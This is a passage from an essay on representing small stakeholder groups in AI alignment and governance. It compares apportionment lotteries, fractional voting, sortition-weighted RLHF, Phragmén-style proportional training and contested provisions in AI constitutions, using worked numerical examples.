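A guarantee treats H like E, which is more than three times as large. A lottery can give a smaller group a smaller chance.

The crudest version is to draw all 25 members at random from the 1,000 people. G would have no member in 57 percent of draws. Even E, which has a claim to a full seat, would have no member in 36 percent, and the four smallest groups would all have members in only about 3 percent.

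Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a more careful lottery in *Stochastic apportionment* (2004). Each group first gets the whole-number part of its claim, and only the leftover seats depend on a draw. A group's chance of getting one of those seats equals the fractional part of its claim, so on average it gets exactly its ideal claim. The lottery always satisfies the quota rule.

| Group | Ideal claim | No member if all 25 are drawn at random | No member under Grimmett's lottery |
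|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.00 | 36% | 0% |
| F | 0.65 | 51% | 35% |
| G | 0.55 | 57% | 45% |
| H | 0.30 | 74% | 70% |

If each group had its own draw, the council might get three or five extra members instead of four. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024) explains how to avoid this by using a single random number. In the example, we lay the fractions end to end on a line: 0.25 for A, 0.75 each for B, C and D, then 0.65 for F, 0.55 for G and 0.30 for H. The line is exactly 4 units long. We pick a random number between 0 and 1, mark that point, and make three more marks at intervals of one unit. Each group with a mark in its stretch of the line gets a seat. If the number is 0.2, the marks fall at 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2, and the seats go to A, C, D and G.

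The order of the groups on the line affects which groups can win seats together, but not any group's chance of winning one. F, G and H lie side by side here and cover 1.5 units, so one or two of them always get a seat. If organisers shuffle the groups first, they lose this guarantee, but nobody can accuse them of rigging the order.

If organisers repeated the draw for a larger council, a group could lose a seat it had won on the smaller one. *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins* (Gölz, Peters and Procaccia, 2022) presents a lottery that prevents this while keeping the exact averages and the quota rule.

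Lotteries have two advantages over the pure Sainte-Laguë method for a council of stakeholder groups. First, they work even for groups whose size never changes. H never gets a seat under Sainte-Laguë, but would serve in about three terms out of ten under a lottery. Second, a group can't expect to gain seats by splitting, so nobody has to judge whether the resulting groups are real. If B divides itself into ten groups of 27, each has a claim of 0.675 seats, and together they can expect 6.75, the same as B can expect undivided.

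The drawback is that H still has nobody on the council most of the time, and whoever it sends will usually be new to the job. A fixed rota would at least remove the luck. Over 20 terms, F could serve 13 times, G 11 times and H six times, which matches their claims. But everyone would know the rota in advance, so the large groups could put off a decision that G cares about until G's term was over.

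### Votes in fractions

Rounding is necessary only because each seat carries one whole vote. A council could instead give each group a number of votes equal to its ideal claim, so that A has 10.25 votes, G has 0.55 and H has 0.30, and every group's representation ratio would then be 1.

G would lose a little power this way and H would gain some. If groups vote as blocs and a rule needs more than half of the 25 votes to pass, G decides the result in 6 of the 128 ways the other groups can split, or 4.7 percent, compared with 6.3 percent under the pure method. H decides the result in 2 of the 128, or 1.6 percent, whereas it had no vote under the pure method.

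Fractional votes also allow organisers to treat speaking and voting separately, as Mansbridge's distinction between the two tasks suggests. They could fill the council by Huntington-Hill, so that every group has a member, and then weight the votes. A's nine members would have 1.14 votes each and H's member 0.30. A would then have no reason to complain about losing its tenth seat, and splitting would give B more speakers but no more votes. But other members may not listen carefully to someone with less than a third of a vote.

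Exact proportionality is possible here because organisers can choose any weight. It usually isn't possible when the seats themselves carry different weights, as when the chair has more influence than an ordinary member. *Apportionment with Weighted Seats*, by Chingoma, Endriss and colleagues, gives a simple example with two equally large parties and two seats, one worth 99 points and the other worth 1. Each party deserves 50 points, but no allocation of the seats gives either party that amount. A council that appoints a chair or a drafting team therefore can't assume that fair seat numbers mean fair influence.

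### Weighting feedback instead of members

Organisers can also apply weights while training the model, without a council. The feedback used in training often comes from whoever signed up, so some groups supply too many of the judgements and others too few. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, try to correct this with the procedure that citizens' assemblies use to draw a representative panel from a skewed pool of volunteers.

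Sana and colleagues began with 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers, and set quotas for seven attributes, including age, religion and education, to match American adults. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. An algorithm then set the odds of drawing each possible panel so that the person least likely to get a place had as high a chance as possible. One version of the training used only the ratings from one panel drawn by this lottery, and the other used everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of getting a place.

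An AI judge compared the resulting models on 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from Anthropic's 2023 experiment. With the largest model, the single panel's version beat a model trained on everyone's unweighted ratings 62 percent of the time, compared with only 52 percent for the weighted version.

This gap is puzzling, because the weighted version has the same training objective as the average of all possible panels. If representativeness were the whole explanation, the weighted version and the single panel should have done about equally well. The single panel's ratings changed the model more, but the ranking stayed the same when Sana and colleagues shortened the training to compensate. They drew only one panel, so the result may be partly due to chance.

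The quotas also do little for very small groups. They cover one attribute at a time, so they don't ensure that a panel includes, say, older members of a small religion. People who answered "Other" or preferred not to say had no quota.

Even with perfect weights, G would have only 2.2 percent of the say on each question, so it would lose every time if training settled every question in favour of the most popular answer.

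### Sharing out the decisions

This problem affects much larger minorities too. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), imagines that 60 percent of the people who rate a model's answers dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them. If they vote on each prompt separately, the majority wins every time and the model learns never to use emojis. Peters suggests treating the prompts as a series and keeping track of whose preferences have already won. About 40 percent of the answers would then include emojis.

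He proposes a rule that Phragmén devised in Sweden in 1894 for parliamentary elections. Each decision can be pictured as a load of one unit, which its supporters share equally. The rule picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest total load per person. Suppose three people oppose emojis and two favour them. The three win the first prompt because they would each carry 1/3, while the two would each carry 1/2. The two win the second prompt because another win would bring the three to 2/3 each. The three win the third. The fourth is a tie, and whichever side loses it wins the fifth, so the three win three of the five prompts and the two win the other two.

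Peters and his coauthors proved that if 30 percent of the voters share at least one acceptable option in every round, this rule will satisfy them in at least 30 percent of the rounds. A group that agrees in only some rounds gets a weaker guarantee.

When groups never agree, Phragmén's rule is the D'Hondt method with decisions in place of seats. If all eight groups in the example wanted different answers every time, G would first get its way on the 42nd prompt and H on the 80th. A model that answers millions of prompts can give H very nearly 1.2 percent of the answers, which a council of 25 can't do with its seats. The rounding problem returns if the council uses the rule for its own agenda, because a council that settles forty questions in a term would still decide none of them in G's favor.

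Peters says training a model like this would require data that records who made each judgement, and few datasets do. Peters also says nobody knows whether the later steps of training would preserve the proportions.

### What proportional training has achieved

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* offers a method that uses only anonymous comparisons between pairs of answers. People with the same favourite answer count as a group, and the model should give each answer roughly in proportion to the size of the group that favours it. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, ordinary training makes the model give that answer every time, while this method would make it do so 51 percent of the time.

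With more than two answers, comparisons give only an upper limit on the size of each group. If 20 percent of people prefer an answer to its strongest rival, at most 20 percent can have it as their favourite. The method calculates this limit for each answer and scales the limits so that they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose half the people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 30 percent rank them Y, X, Z, and 20 percent rank them Z, Y, X. The limits are 50, 50 and 20 percent, so the model would give the three answers about 42, 42 and 17 percent of the time. The group that ranks Z first gets five sixths of its share. Y gets more than its share because so many people rank it second.

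The paper also proves that, with *M* possible answers, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is a fifth if there are ten answers. A method that always picks the answer that beats every other by majority vote, when there is one, cannot provide any such guarantee. A group with share *w* that lies about its preferences can raise its favourite answer to at most (w + 1)/2 of the total. For G this limit is 51 percent, which is not very reassuring, although the gains from lying were tiny in the paper's own test.

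That test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training left at least one group without any recommendation of its favourite film. The new method gave the worst-served group about half its share, but people preferred its recommendations to random ones only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for ordinary training. When the researchers trained a small language model to choose between ten colours, the worst-served group got only 9 percent of its share, while a standard training method gave it nothing.

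A model trained like this varies its answers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether a single fixed rule can be proportional. The rule scores each item on several features, such as the length and caution of an answer, and ranks the items by their weighted total. Each group has its own preferred weights. The usual compromise is to average the weights, but if two groups want exactly opposite things, the average ranks items as the larger group would, and the smaller group disagrees with every comparison.

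Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean. It treats each set of weights as a direction and picks the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the groups' directions, counting each group in proportion to its size. With two opposite groups of 60 and 40 percent, the chosen direction lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. Its ranking agrees with the majority on 60 percent of comparisons and with the minority on 40 percent. They prove that if the items are spread evenly in all directions, then in the long run the ranking agrees with each group on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population.

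This promise is worth little to G, because it guarantees agreement on only 2.2 percent of comparisons, and a random ranking would agree with G on half. The compromise between opposite groups, a direction 72 degrees from the majority's, puts most of its weight on a feature that neither group cares about. If the two groups disagreed only about caution, for example, the fixed rule might rank answers mainly by length.

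No fixed rule of this kind can guarantee every group its share within each batch of items, although the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches get larger. Baharav and colleagues tested several rules on people's judgements about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations. People weighted the features so similarly that all the rules did about equally well. The angular mean did clearly better than the plain average only when the researchers kept just the two features that divided people most. Developers should therefore check whether people disagree enough for a proportional training rule to matter before adopting one.

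### When splitting decisions makes sense

Taking turns suits matters of taste, such as emojis, formality and the choice of illustrations, where nobody is harmed if the model sometimes follows the other preference. But a setting that users can change is better if the model can find out what they want, because someone who hates emojis gains little from seeing them in only 40 percent of answers.

A proportional rule doesn't suit questions of fact. Peters points out that people's ratings mix judgements of quality with judgements of value. If 30 percent of raters believe something false, the model shouldn't say it in 30 percent of its answers.

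Permissions are also hard to split. Suppose 60 percent of people want the model to refuse a certain kind of request and 40 percent want it to help. A model that helped in 40 percent of cases would treat identical requests differently for no reason it could give the user. It also wouldn't be much of a compromise, because users can ask again, and 92 percent of them would get help within five attempts.

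Rights shouldn't be allocated by group size. Even if a third of the population wanted the model to insult H's members, the model should never do so. A council would have to settle such limits first and apply a proportional rule only to the remaining decisions. H has more reason than anyone to insist on that order, because getting its way in 1.2 percent of decisions would hardly make up for losing its protection in the rest.

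Small groups may also need something that a share of the model's answers can't provide. Suppose again that G's members are blind and want the model to describe images. Descriptions in 2.2 percent of all answers would be useless to them and would puzzle everyone else. They need a rule that the model describes images whenever a user is blind or asks for a description. Such a rule would hardly inconvenience the majority, so G's best hope is to persuade the others to adopt it, and G needs somebody who can explain why it matters.

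### Writing the disagreement down

A group that fails to persuade the others may still get its position into the text. Beltoft and colleagues propose that an AI constitution should mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Most provisions would be settled, including those based on human rights. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open until someone deploys the model, for example because countries' laws conflict.

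A contested provision contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who supports each and why. All versions have the same standing. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and involves a recognisable part of the population, not just a few individuals. Whoever asks for a provision to be treated as contested must show that it meets these conditions. The same body drafts every version, because otherwise the minority's text might be worse written and lose for that reason alone.

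Any participant can ask for contested status, so H could do so without a seat. None of the conditions concerns group size, and a group whose view has lost ten times in a row would have a written record to prove it. The record also gives later councils an alternative they could adopt, much as a dissenting opinion in a constitutional court sometimes becomes the law.

How much this helps the minority depends on what the model does with a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to those who train and deploy the model. The model might describe both positions, follow the main version unless a particular service chooses the other, or hand the question to a human. A developer could also have the model follow the main version everywhere, leaving the minority with only its paragraph. The committee also decides whether to grant contested status, so H would still have to convince a majority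 that its disagreement is real.

Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens chosen by lot. Some citizens acted in bad faith, by proposing harmful provisions or flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement. The process kept working until 55 percent of citizens were proposing harmful provisions, or 80 percent were filing false claims.

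Giving developers more seats seemed to make the constitution much safer. When at least three quarters of the citizens acted in bad faith, almost everything in the constitution was typically harmful if developers held a quarter of the seats, and almost nothing was if they held three quarters. But this result follows largely from the simulation's assumption that every developer acts in good faith. It is not a reason to give developers more seats on a real council, where the other members are there partly to check the developer.

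Even without bad actors, items were delayed. The committee could handle 20 per round, and an average of 465 were still waiting after 100 rounds. It recognised 82 percent of genuine disagreements when everyone was honest, but averaged only 46 percent across the runs with false claims, mainly because those claims crowded out the real ones. Such a queue would especially disadvantage a small group with one important objection, so a council might reserve part of each meeting for groups without a seat.

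The simulation can't show whether small groups would benefit, because its citizens don't belong to any groups. It gives honest committee members a 90 percent chance of correctly judging whether a disagreement belongs to a real part of the population. The committee's 25 citizens are also drawn by lot from a pool of 1,000, as in the crudest lottery for the example council. If G's 22 people were in that pool, the committee would have no member from G in 57 percent of draws, and people from other groups would then decide whether G's disagreement was genuine.
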